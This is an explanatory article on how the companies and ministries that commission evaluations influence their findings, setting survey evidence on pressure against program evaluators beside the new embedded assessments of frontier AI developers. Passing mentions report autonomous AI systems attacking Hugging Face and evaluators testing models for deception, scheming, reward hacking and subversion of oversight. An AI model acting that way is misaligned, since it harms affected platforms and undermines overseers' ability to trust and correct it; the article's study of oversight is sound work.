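# Commissioner influence on third-party audits of frontier AI developers

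## Commissioned evaluation and who tests frontier AI models

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bring in outside organisations to test the models and check the companies' safety claims. The company usually picks the outside organisation and agrees the terms of the work with it, and controls the models, records and staff the work depends on. Commissioner influence is the effect that the party ordering an evaluation has on its conduct and findings. The subject has a longer history in program evaluation, the professional study of whether public programmes work, where government departments and foundations commonly hire outside teams to judge schemes they run or fund.

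Third-party testing of AI models changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Until then, outsiders mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. In September, the heads of several developers promised embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman made this promise for OpenAI after news that its autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had named the outside evaluators who would get this access.

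### Terms

Program evaluation uses social research methods to assess public programmes. An evaluator studying a job-training scheme might compare the later earnings of people who took the course with those of similar people who did not, then judge whether the difference was worth the cost. The commissioner, or client, orders the evaluation and agrees its terms. The evaluator, an outside person or organisation, carries out the assessment and draws the conclusions. In AI, the commissioner is usually the developer being evaluated.

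The AI field uses some of the older terms in different senses. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call a system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. They use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. They use "assessment" for work that involves either or both. In everyday use, AI researchers often mean something narrower by "evaluation", a set of test questions or tasks run on a model, whereas a program evaluator would mean the whole study.

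A third-party assessment is any examination of a developer's models or practices by an outside organisation. An audit is a third-party assessment that uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires deep and secure access. They judged that frontier AI auditing by that standard did not yet exist in December 2025, although they counted one outside review of an Anthropic risk report among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. People in the industry use the word "audit" more loosely.

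The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three functions of third-party assessment. Outsiders may confirm that the developer's own tests were sound, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or supplement the developer's staff by designing a specialised test or helping out during a busy period. An outsider in the third role is closer to a contractor than to an auditor.

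Independence is the hardest of these terms to define. Its core meaning is freedom from interests and controls that could change the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets more specific conditions. Under these, a developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should accept no contingent fee (payment that depends on its findings). The letter also calls for full editorial control and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An organisation can meet some of these conditions and miss others, for example by taking no money from a developer but still needing its permission for any access.

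### The course of a commissioned evaluation

Suppose a labour ministry wants to study whether its job-training scheme works. The study will have roughly nine steps, and the ministry will have a decision to make at each one.

| Step | What the client can decide |
|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | The client decides which of its programmes an outsider will examine, and when, and it can leave a troubled one off the list. |
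| Writing the questions | In the terms of reference, the document that defines the job, the client can ask whether trainees found work or only whether they liked the course. |
| Picking the evaluator | The client decides whether to invite open bids or approach one firm, and how much weight to give to price, method and past dealings. |
| Granting access | The client decides which files, sites and employees the evaluator may reach, and how soon. |
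| Fieldwork | While the evaluator gathers and analyses evidence, the client can accept or refuse changes of plan and can tell its staff how far to cooperate. |
| Draft | The client can decide who in its own ranks reads the first version and whether the text is complete enough to count as delivered. |
| Client comments | The client can correct errors of fact, dispute an interpretation or ask for a different finding. |
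| Publication | Unless a law or the contract settles the matter, the client decides whether the report comes out, when, and in what form. |
| Next contract | The client decides whether to hire the same evaluator again, and both sides know this from the start. |

Real studies are less orderly. Questions change once fieldwork begins, and a draft may go back and forth several times. Contracts also limit the client's control over some of these decisions. An analytic autonomy clause gives the evaluator alone the right to choose methods and to interpret and write up the results. By contrast, a pre-publication review clause entitles the client to read the report before release, and sometimes to approve or redact it.

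Most of what a client does during an evaluation is ordinary management. Pressure is an attempt by an interested party to change the evaluation's conduct or findings, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Distortion is influence that makes the reported findings differ from what the evidence supports.

AI assessments follow much the same steps, usually under confidential contracts. But Transluce, an American nonprofit research lab, published the main terms of a six-week pilot at OpenAI before the work began, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026). Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task). OpenAI had the right to approve each member of the team and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts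 of interest.

Transluce has access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working toward an answer). It can also read selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's argument that its systems are safe. Transluce can ask for more during the fieldwork, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

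OpenAI receives the draft report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full text and hears disputes that the company's executives have not resolved. The two sides intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still open. The six-week assessment began only in early December 2026, so these terms show who may decide what, but not yet how anyone has used that power.

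### The organisations that test frontier models

Outside testers, including the best-known ones, tend to specialise by type of danger. For GPT-5, its main model of 2025, OpenAI arranged external assessments of long-horizon autonomy (how far a model can carry a long task by itself); scheming, deception and subversion of oversight; help with planning biology laboratory work; and offensive hacking.

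METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them. METR began by measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research, and has more recently examined whether agents might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone would notice. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in those months in which four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from agents working inside the companies. In October Anthropic said that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's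 plan for METR is narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which its *About Apollo* defines as advanced AI systems covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024. Until January 2026 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to smaller projects. It then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because a nonprofit would struggle to meet demand for its work at scale. The new company has investors and a product arm,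 which sells a tool for monitoring AI coding agents. One of its three board seats belongs to a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They would study, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting human control and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

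SecureBio and Irregular cover two narrower fields. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether models give people practical help with dangerous biology, such as solving problems that arise in a virology laboratory. Anthropic named it as one of its evaluators in October 2026. Irregular, a venture-backed security company, tests how well models can attack computer systems and how well developers' defences hold. It was called Pattern Labs until 2025, and OpenAI listed it under that name in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), alongside METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes.

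The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models' hacking skill, their ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, their autonomous behaviour and the strength of their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It focuses on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and has also published evaluations of Chinese models. Both were called "AI Safety Institutes" until 2025. They are not contractors for developers, but they have been able to test unreleased models only when developers chose to give them access. Brundage and colleagues report that such tests found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

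The list grew in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Transluce and Goodfire alongside METR and Apollo. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thought this looked a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation.

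### Ministries and developers as clients

A ministry that commissions a study of its own scheme has its budget and reputation at stake, and a developer that invites outside testers may have a product launch at stake. In both cases, the party with the most at stake in the result sets the terms. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, typically through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. OpenAI has moved towards setting terms for the field as a whole. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to. One of the principles is time to fix problems before publication.

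In program evaluation, most clients are public bodies, which answer to a legislature and, in many countries, are subject to freedom-of-information law. AI developers, by contrast, are companies with investors and rivals, and although some legal duties now apply to them, much outside testing remains voluntary. Henry Papadatos, director of the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' transparency efforts were good but rested only on their goodwill (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026).

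A ministry can also choose among many consultancies, universities and research institutes, but the Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Developers tend to use the same ones. People at the evaluators and the developers also know each other. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. Companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to judge what models can do.

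Audits of frontier AI developers also rely more on secret evidence than program evaluations do. Program evaluators handle confidential material too, especially personal records, but they can often publish their methods and summary data in enough detail for others to check the reasoning. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It instead shows the material to evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on such evidence. Readers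 can therefore see where they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot reproduce it.

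## How often evaluators report pressure to change findings

Readers who cannot check an evaluation have to trust that nobody persuaded the evaluator to change the findings. Researchers in several countries have asked program evaluators whether anyone had pressured them to do so. The answers, mostly from members of professional societies, show that such pressure is common but not how many evaluations it affects.

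### Three surveys of professional societies

The largest survey was of American Evaluation Association members. *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) describes an anonymous questionnaire sent to a random sample of more than 2,500 members, of whom 37% replied. Of those who replied, 42% said a key stakeholder had at some point pressed them to misrepresent findings, and 70% of that group had met such pressure more than once. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the evaluation, including programme staff as well as the client. The responses are older than the article, since Morris (2009) had already presented results from 940 members in a conference paper with the same title.

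The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look more positive, or less negative, than the evaluator thought they were. In nearly 40% of episodes, the evaluator believed that the person knew this was a request for misrepresentation. In the rest, the person may have thought the request was fair. Respondents judged that 16% of all episodes ended in actual misrepresentation. They were least satisfied ethically when someone had changed a report without their consent. Just under a third of those who had faced pressure thought something could have prevented it. Morris and Clark conclude that evaluators handle most incidents reasonably well, but this conclusion relies on the evaluators' own accounts.

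Lyn Pleger and Fritz Sager, of the University of Bern, put similar questions to members of the Swiss Evaluation Society in May and June 2014. *Die Beeinflussung in der Evaluationstätigkeit in der Schweiz* (2016) reports that 157 of the 473 members invited (33%) replied. Because the study was about evaluators, the questionnaire ended at once for the 22% who said they commissioned evaluations. Of the remaining 123 people, 61 said they had experienced influence on their work. The introduction had told them to count only negative influence and to read "influence" as a synonym for exerting pressure.

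Few of the evaluators who reported pressure had experienced it only once. In *Wissensbeschaffung in der Bundesverwaltung*, a set of lecture slides, Sager (2019) reports that 10% had experienced it once, 35% twice, 32% three to six times and 12% seven times or more, while 11% did not know how often. Pleger and Sager write that pressure was not an isolated event for 90% of those affected, but that figure includes the 11% who did not know. The share who said they had experienced it more than once was 79%.

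Of the 53 external evaluators in Sager's slides, 46 named the person who had commissioned the evaluation as a source of pressure to change findings, 20 named other project staff, and 11 named their own superior.

*Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016), a second article on the survey, reports that 60% of respondents had received requests to distort the content of their results. This must be 60% of those who had experienced pressure, because only they saw the later questions, or about 30% of all the evaluators who answered. Pressure was more common in summative evaluations, which judge what a programme has achieved, than in formative ones, which aim to improve a programme while it is running.

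According to Sager, clients had asked 80% of the affected evaluators for changes that went beyond rewording. His slides show that, of 44 external evaluators, two made the changes, six refused, 32 reached a compromise and four did not know. Sager concludes that few evaluators give in, "or at least" few admit it. The 32 compromises make even that hard to judge, because a compromise could mean softening an adjective or removing a chapter.

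The German survey was the first of the three to be published. In *Unabhängigkeit von Evaluationen*, Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke (2011) asked evaluators online how often they had experienced each of seven client demands, on a scale from 1 ("I have never experienced this") to 6 ("very often"). Between 165 and 170 people answered for each demand, and Emrich (2014) reprints their answers in *Evaluation zwischen Angebot und Nachfrage*.

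| What the client demanded | Evaluators who had met it at least once | Evaluators who answered 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording of individual sentences | 88% | 37% |
| A more positive presentation of the results | 75% | 22% |
| A different method | 72% | 16% |
| Different conclusions from the results | 63% | 16% |
| Distortion of the content | 55% | 9% |
| Different data sources | 54% | 7% |
| A more negative presentation of the results | 26% | 2% |

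Several of these demands can be proper. A client may know of a better data source, or may want a sentence reworded because it is wrong. Demands to distort the content are improper, and more than half of the German evaluators had received one at least once, though few had received them often. Among both German and Swiss evaluators, rewording was the most frequent request and a more negative presentation was the rarest.

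Stockmann and colleagues describe influence as frequent but usually subtle, and say it often got clients the changes they wanted. Their conclusion is more pessimistic than that of the American survey. Both could be right if most of the changes clients obtained were small, but neither survey included the comparison of draft and final reports needed to check this.

### The four-country comparison

Pleger, Sager, Morris and two of the German researchers later compared these surveys with a British one in *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (2017). In all four countries, the person who commissioned the evaluation was the main source of pressure. *Don't you forget about me* (Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn, 2023), a study of American clients, also reviews the earlier research and reaches the same conclusion. It attributes the pressure to the client's power over the scope,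 methods and resources of the work.

The countries differ much more in how common pressure is. In Sager's slides, the share of evaluators who had experienced it was 42% in the United States, 50% in Switzerland, 79% in Germany and 83% in the United Kingdom. According to the comparison, Germany's strong state tradition might explain why its clients press harder than American or Swiss ones. German evaluators were no more inclined to give way, which the comparison attributes to professional principle.

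Differences between the questionnaires may explain as much of the variation in reported pressure as differences between the countries. The American survey used the serious word "misrepresentation". The German survey showed all respondents a list of specific demands, starting with mild ones. In the Swiss survey, an evaluator who considered requests for rewording part of the job could answer "no" to the opening question and never see the list.

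The British figure measures something different from the other figures. It matches the share of government-commissioned academics in LSE GV314 Group and Page (2014), *Evaluation under contract*, who reported at least one of three things on a recent project: officials were involved in framing the research questions, had too much contact with them, or asked for substantial changes to the draft. Officials can help frame the questions without asking the evaluator to misrepresent anything.

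The gap of 8 percentage points between the American and Swiss figures could also be due to chance in who replied. The comparison used 905 American answers and 123 Swiss ones, so the margin of error by the usual formula is about 3 points for the American figure and 9 for the Swiss one. The 29-point gap between Switzerland and Germany is too wide to be due to chance.

Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016), a summary that Pleger and Sager wrote for a general audience, gives figures for repeated pressure of 70% in the United States and 49% in Germany. As they word it, the American figure is a share of the evaluators who had met pressure, and the German one is a share of the society's members. Calculated on the same basis as the German figure, the American one would be about 29% (70% of the 42% who had met pressure). Repeated pressure would then be more common in Germany, although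 the raw percentage is higher for the United States.

### The members who did not reply

Nearly two thirds of the American sample never answered, and nobody knows what they would have said. The share of the whole sample that had met pressure is the sum of two parts:

share of the whole sample = (0.37 × 0.42) + (0.63 × share among those who did not reply)

If none of the members who did not respond had ever faced pressure to change findings, the share of all members who had would be about 16%. If all of them had, it would be about 79%. The true figure depends on how closely the nonrespondents resemble the members who responded.

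| Share of non-respondents who had met pressure | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| 21% (half the respondents' rate) | 29% |
| 42% (the same rate) | 42% |
| All | 79% |

The Swiss survey gives a similar lower bound. If 22% of all 473 members were clients, the same share as among those who replied, then about 369 were evaluators, and the 61 who reported pressure were 17% of them.

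These figures could be too high or too low. Evaluators who want to talk about being pressured are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, which would raise the figures. Those who once gave in may ignore the invitation because they would rather forget the episode, which would lower them. The first effect is probably stronger, since it is familiar from surveys on many other subjects, but none of these studies measured it. Even the minimum, 16% of a sample of 2,500, is about 400 people who say that someone pressed them to misrepresent their findings.

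### From a career to a single evaluation

In the American, Swiss and German surveys, evaluators reported whether they had ever been pressured to change their findings. Readers of an evaluation want to know how likely such pressure was in that particular case, and that probability is much lower.

In a simple model where every evaluator has completed *n* evaluations, each with the same independent chance *p* of pressure, the share who have met pressure at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that share to equal 42%, *p* has to be about 10% if each evaluator has completed five evaluations, about 2.7% if 20, and about 1% if 50. The same survey result therefore fits very different risks per evaluation, depending on how many evaluations the respondents had completed.

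If pressure were random, as the model assumes, only about a quarter of the affected evaluators would have experienced it twice or more, but Morris and Clark found that 70% had. Pressure must therefore be concentrated on some evaluators, presumably because of the clients they work for or the subjects they study. If most clients never pressure evaluators and a few do so habitually, the average rate is a poor guide to the likelihood of pressure in a particular evaluation.

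Repeated episodes also raise the average. A rough count from the Swiss breakdown, using the lowest number in each band and leaving out people who did not know, gives a little over three episodes for each affected evaluator, or about 1.6 for each evaluator who answered. If each evaluator had done 20 evaluations, that would be about eight episodes per 100 evaluations, and if each had done 50, about three. These rates are illustrations, because the number of evaluations behind the answers is a guess.

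Morris and Clark's figure of 16% for actual misrepresentation uses yet another base, the episodes in which someone applied pressure. It does not mean that 16% of evaluations are misleading, and it leaves out reports that evaluators slanted without being pressured.

### Pressure that respondents do not recognise

Several Swiss evaluators commented on the survey that real influence was subtler than its questions allowed for. They said clients seldom make demands. Instead, clients express wishes, polish a questionnaire or a draft for weeks, cause delays, or mention how another evaluator would have done the work. One respondent thought that economic dependence on clients could influence the work more than the clients themselves did. A survey about pressure from clients can't record cases where an evaluator softens a paragraph with the next contract in mind, which the British researchers call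 "docility".

Evaluators may also have come to see some accommodation of clients as part of their job. In Sager's slides, Swiss respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The statement that a good evaluator fits the results to the client's expectations and needs averaged 2.9, with widely spread answers. The statement that a good evaluator presents only the actual results, without downplaying or exaggerating them, averaged 5.0. Some respondents evidently saw no conflict between the two. German evaluators were stricter, averaging 2.0 on a similar statement about the client's interests. This might be one more reason why they reported more pressure, since people who expect to work without interference are more likely to notice it.

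Evaluators may also make the opposite mistake and take a fair correction for an attack. One Swiss respondent thought it legitimate for a client to propose corrections to a report, and another described a grey area between constructive dialogue and influence. Pleger and Sager accept that this mistake is possible, and add that evaluators and clients probably do not mean the same thing by "pressure".

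Pleger and Sager also asked whether the person applying the pressure had been aware of urging a false or inaccurate account. About a fifth of respondents said yes, 9% said no, 43% had encountered both kinds of case, and around a third could not tell. Pleger and Sager infer that the influence was unintended in about half of all cases. The answers do not support a number that exact, because the percentages are of evaluators, not cases, and an evaluator who has seen both kinds may have seen nine of one and one of the other.

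Asking people whether they gave in to pressure is harder still, because anyone who truthfully answers "yes" is admitting to professional misconduct. Emrich suggests indirect questioning, a family of techniques that hide each person's true answer. In one version, each respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person gave in. If 60% of the group say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who told the truth, which means about a fifth of the group gave in.

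### Putting the question to AI evaluators

All of these answers come from people who study public programmes, and the latest date from 2014. It is reasonable to expect from them that some AI developers will press their evaluators, but not to estimate how often. A pilot assessment at a developer has little in common with a ministry's tenth study of job training, and AI evaluators have had less time to encounter pressure.

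A similar survey of AI evaluators would also have trouble keeping respondents anonymous. The British researchers did not compare government departments because some had commissioned so few reports that the answers might have identified people. Very few organisations assess frontier models, and they do so for very few developers, so an evaluator who described one incident in any detail could easily identify both the evaluator and the developer.

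The coin toss would not solve this, because averaging out the noise that protects respondents takes a large group. If a fifth of evaluators had given in, a survey of 900 people would estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points. With 100 people, the margin would be about 19 points, making the estimate barely distinguishable from zero.

Because there are so few assessments, recording requests for each one would be more practical. Transluce has promised to list the access it requested and OpenAI refused. Evaluators could similarly list the changes a developer requested to the draft and their response to each. This would give a rate per assessment, which none of the three society surveys could provide, but it would miss anything the evaluator had already left out of the first draft.

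## What clients say they do, and how comment differs from distortion

A record of every change a client requested would include both corrections of plain errors and attempts to slant the findings, and someone would have to tell them apart. Pleger and Sager built a model for this purpose after Swiss evaluators disagreed about what counts as influence. Schmidli and colleagues used the model to ask American clients about their own conduct. Most respondents admitted to something the model classes as harmful, but the most common admission was asking an evaluator to reword a sentence, which is often innocent.

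### Four types of influence

*Betterment, undermining, support and distortion* (Pleger and Sager, 2018) sorts influence into four types along two dimensions. Influence is constructive if it helps the research and destructive if it harms it. It is explicit if the client acts openly, for instance by making a demand, and implicit if the client works through hints or delays.

| | Constructive | Destructive |
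|---|---|---|
| Explicit | **Betterment:** the client points out how the evaluator could improve the study. | **Distortion:** the client demands a more positive account, or announces beforehand which results it expects. |
| Implicit | **Support:** the client hands over relevant information early and backs the evaluator's efforts to do good work. | **Undermining:** the client drags out the work with endless amendments, or decides whom the evaluator may interview. |

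In this model, "distortion" covers an open attempt to slant the findings, even if the evaluator refuses and the report stays accurate.

The types also overlap in practice. In the first version of their model (2016), Pleger and Sager classed a demand for a more positive presentation as distortion and a request to reword an evaluative sentence as "restraint", their earlier name for undermining. But a client may get a more positive presentation by asking for one sentence after another to be reworded.

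The 2018 version added three questions to help an evaluator decide whether a particular act is constructive or destructive:

- Awareness: does the client know what it is doing?
- Intention: would the consequences lower the quality of the evaluation?
- Accordance: would the consequences violate scientific standards?

Influence is constructive if the answer to all three questions is no, and it becomes more destructive with each yes. Schmidli and colleagues add that accordance matters most.

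If the awareness question is taken literally, the answer is yes for a client who knowingly corrects a wrong date, so the correction does not get the three noes it should. It makes more sense to ask whether the client knows that the change would mislead, which is roughly how the question was worded for evaluators in the Swiss survey. Even then, the answer is more useful for assigning blame than for judging the report. Many Swiss evaluators thought that clients interfered because they knew too little about data and methods. An official who honestly misreads a table, and talks the evaluator into the same misreading, does readers as much harm as one who lies about it. The name "intention" is also confusing, because that question is about consequences, not motives.

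### Requests that an evaluator should accept

In *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports*, Perrin (2019) argues that nobody may ask evaluators to distort or misrepresent their findings, but that evaluators are not above criticism and should be as open to feedback as anyone else. They therefore have to judge each request on its merits. Perrin disagrees with some evaluators, who regard any pressure to change a report as an attack on their independence.

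Clients often know things that the evaluator doesn't. A ministry may notice that the draft uses last year's budget, or know that a course closed for two months because of a flood. One respondent to the Swiss survey argued that interpreting results always involves discretion, so a client and an evaluator with different background knowledge can reasonably disagree. The respondent also thought that work done under contract could not be absolutely independent. Another wrote that an evaluation meant to help people learn has to adapt, up to a point, to what those people can take in.

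Because evaluators have discretion, a client can also do harm without asking for anything false. If each result can be read in several ways, the client can press for the most favourable reading every time. Each choice would be defensible, but the report as a whole would be too favourable. Schmidli and colleagues therefore say that clients may supply data and correct factual errors, but should leave the evaluator to interpret the evidence without pushing for a particular reading.

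Swiss federal officials and evaluators discussed a similar division at a meeting in November 2022. They described attempts by various groups to pressure evaluators, some of them considerable, and said that offices handled these attempts very differently. According to *Einblick in die Anwendung der SEVAL-Standards in der Bundesverwaltung* (Attinger, Bise and Zweidler, 2024), the discussion pointed to a need to separate the technical and scientific comments that steering groups (committees overseeing a study) make on drafts from their evaluative and political ones. Some comments fit both categories. "The sample is too small to support this conclusion" is a scientific objection, but a client could also raise it to get an unwelcome conclusion removed.

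### What American clients reported

Schmidli and colleagues surveyed clients in April and May 2019. The United States has no society of evaluation clients, so they collected 55,683 email addresses of people who might have commissioned an evaluation, mostly in government and universities, and also wrote to 1,000 members of the American Evaluation Association. They got 62 usable cases, about one for every 900 emails. Respondents could skip questions, and most results are based on 18 to 40 people. They describe the study as exploratory and its sample as unrepresentative.

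It asked about seven acts that it classed as destructive.

| What the client had done | At least once | More than once |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the evaluator to rephrase evaluative sentences | 17 of 27 (63%) | 16 |
| Referred to how other evaluators would have proceeded | 10 of 26 (38%) | 6 |
| Asked the evaluator to omit certain parts | 8 of 27 (30%) | 3 |
| Asked for a more positive presentation of the results | 7 of 27 (26%) | 5 |
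| Told the evaluator which results it expected | 7 of 27 (26%) | 4 |
| Renegotiated the fee | 7 of 27 (26%) | 6 |
| Withheld important information | 1 of 27 (4%) | 1 |

Schmidli and colleagues combined the answers into an index and concluded that 22 of 26 clients (84%) had used destructive influence at least once. These 26 were not a random sample of American clients. If they had been, the true share would probably lie between about 66% and 94%. But the few people willing to answer a long questionnaire about evaluators' independence may well take that independence more seriously than most clients do.

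The same clients reported even more constructive influence. All 23 who answered the full set of questions had used it more than once, and 14 of them many times. They had discussed methods with evaluators, exchanged ideas for improving quality and supplied information early. One client wrote that requested changes to the recommendations were meant only to make them clearer to a wider audience, not to change the results. Clients who had commissioned more evaluations over more years reported more constructive influence.

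The wording of the questions made that comparison more favourable to clients than it should have been. Several of the constructive items included a good motive. One asked whether the client was generally committed to optimising the evaluation's quality, and few people would say no. The destructive items mostly described an act without giving a reason for it.

### What the 84% counts

The 84% could include clients who once asked for a clearer sentence or renegotiated a fee because the study had grown, so it shouldn't be read as the share of clients who tried to falsify a report. A client who mentions another evaluator's approach may be giving useful advice on method. But each of these acts can also be a form of pressure. A client might cut the fee after seeing an unwelcome draft, or praise a rival to remind the evaluator that there are others to hire.

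Schmidli and colleagues acknowledge that some acts they class as destructive may remove factual errors, and expect this to cause a slight overestimate. The overestimate could be larger, since rewording is by far the most common act on the list. But only 17 clients had asked for rewording, so at least five of the 22 must have qualified through some other act.

A stricter count would include only clients who had asked for omissions or a more positive presentation, announced the results they expected, or withheld information. At least 30% had done one of these things, because 30% had asked for omissions. The published totals do not show how far the groups overlap, so the share could be anywhere from 30% to almost the full 84%. Even an omission can be proper if the passage repeats an earlier one or names a trainee.

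The survey also included one question to measure each destructive type. For distortion, 10 of 29 clients (34%) said they might demand that evaluators shorten certain results. For undermining, 11 of 30 (37%) said their amendments might delay the work. These answers fit the model more closely than the index does, but they have the same weakness, because correcting a serious mistake can also delay the work.

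The index also does not reliably show how often clients did any of this. Seventeen clients fall in the band labelled "once" and five in the band labelled "more than once", yet 16 had asked for rewording more than once. The bands are ranges of a combined score, so a client who asked for rewording more than once can still fall in a lower band if their answers on the other items were low.

Errors in the other direction are also likely, because clients were describing their own behaviour and it is much easier to admit asking for rewording than to admit hiding evidence. The 84% therefore probably overstates harmful conduct, while the figures for the worst acts may be too low.

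### Dissatisfied clients

Twenty of 35 clients (57%) had been unhappy with an evaluation at least once. Of the 21 who gave reasons, 81% blamed the quality of the work and 57% said it had not met their expectations. One complained that the report had not emphasised the project's successes enough. Another complained that the evaluator had toned down findings the client had heard in a verbal briefing, which suggests that clients do not always want a softer report.

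Clients who had been dissatisfied were more likely to report destructive influence. Schmidli and colleagues tested this with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, and obtained a *p*-value of 0.021. If the two were unrelated, a link at least this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time. They found no such link between dissatisfaction and constructive influence.

Their explanation is that disappointed clients want to control the outcome, perhaps because they no longer trust the evaluator to get it right. This is plausible, but the survey cannot show whether the disappointment came before the attempts to influence the report. A client who demanded a flattering report might be dissatisfied because the evaluator refused to write one. Experience alone could also explain the link, because someone who has commissioned 30 evaluations has had more occasions to be disappointed and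 to ask for a rewording than someone who has commissioned two.

Eighteen clients described how they had treated evaluators when dissatisfied. Ten had never used any incentives. Four had suggested that they might not give the evaluator future work, and three had said that they could withdraw the contract. Three had proposed incentives for changing the results, one of which was a threat not to publish the report. Two had asked evaluators to change results and implied that they would suffer if they refused. These groups may overlap, and they are too small to show how common threats are.

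Refusing to rehire someone who did poor work is normal in any trade, but it becomes pressure when the next contract depends on the findings. In *Can research integrity prevail in the market*, an interview study of organisations that do research on commission, one researcher described the danger of getting "burned" by writing something that makes a client unwilling to fund more work. Another had heard several times from a leader in their own organisation that researchers must remember who pays their salaries.

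### What Swiss clients reported

Pleger and Hadorn (2018), in *The big bad wolf's view*, had already surveyed clients in Switzerland. Of the 52 who gave their sector, 92% worked in the public sector, compared with 40% of the American respondents. Differences between the two groups may therefore reflect sector as much as country.

Swiss and American clients both said they wanted honest reports. Asked to rate their agreement from 1 to 6 that a good evaluator presents only the actual findings, Swiss clients averaged 5.3 and American clients 4.7. But Swiss clients also averaged 3.6 on the statement that a good evaluator adjusts the results to the client's expectations and needs. American clients averaged 2.9, the same as the Swiss evaluators in Sager's slides. Some clients may have taken "needs" to mean the need for a usable report, which would be harmless. Others may expect more accommodation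 than evaluators think proper.

The surveys also asked clients how evaluators generally responded to requests for amendments.

| Usual response | American clients (30) | Swiss clients (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a compromise | 70% | 53% |
| Did not make the changes | 27% | 44% |
| Made the changes | 3% | 3% |

Only 14% of external evaluators in the Swiss survey said they refused, far below the 44% that Swiss clients reported, even though one might expect evaluators to exaggerate their firmness. But evaluators were asked about changes that went beyond rewording, in cases where they had felt pressured, while clients were asked about amendments in general. Clients also have a reason to remember refusals, because a refused request does no damage.

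### The silence between clients and evaluators

Of the 32 American clients who answered, 30 said an evaluator had never accused them of pressing for inaccurate results, and two did not know. In Switzerland, one client of 39 recalled such an accusation. Yet 42% of American evaluators and half of Swiss evaluators had reported pressure.

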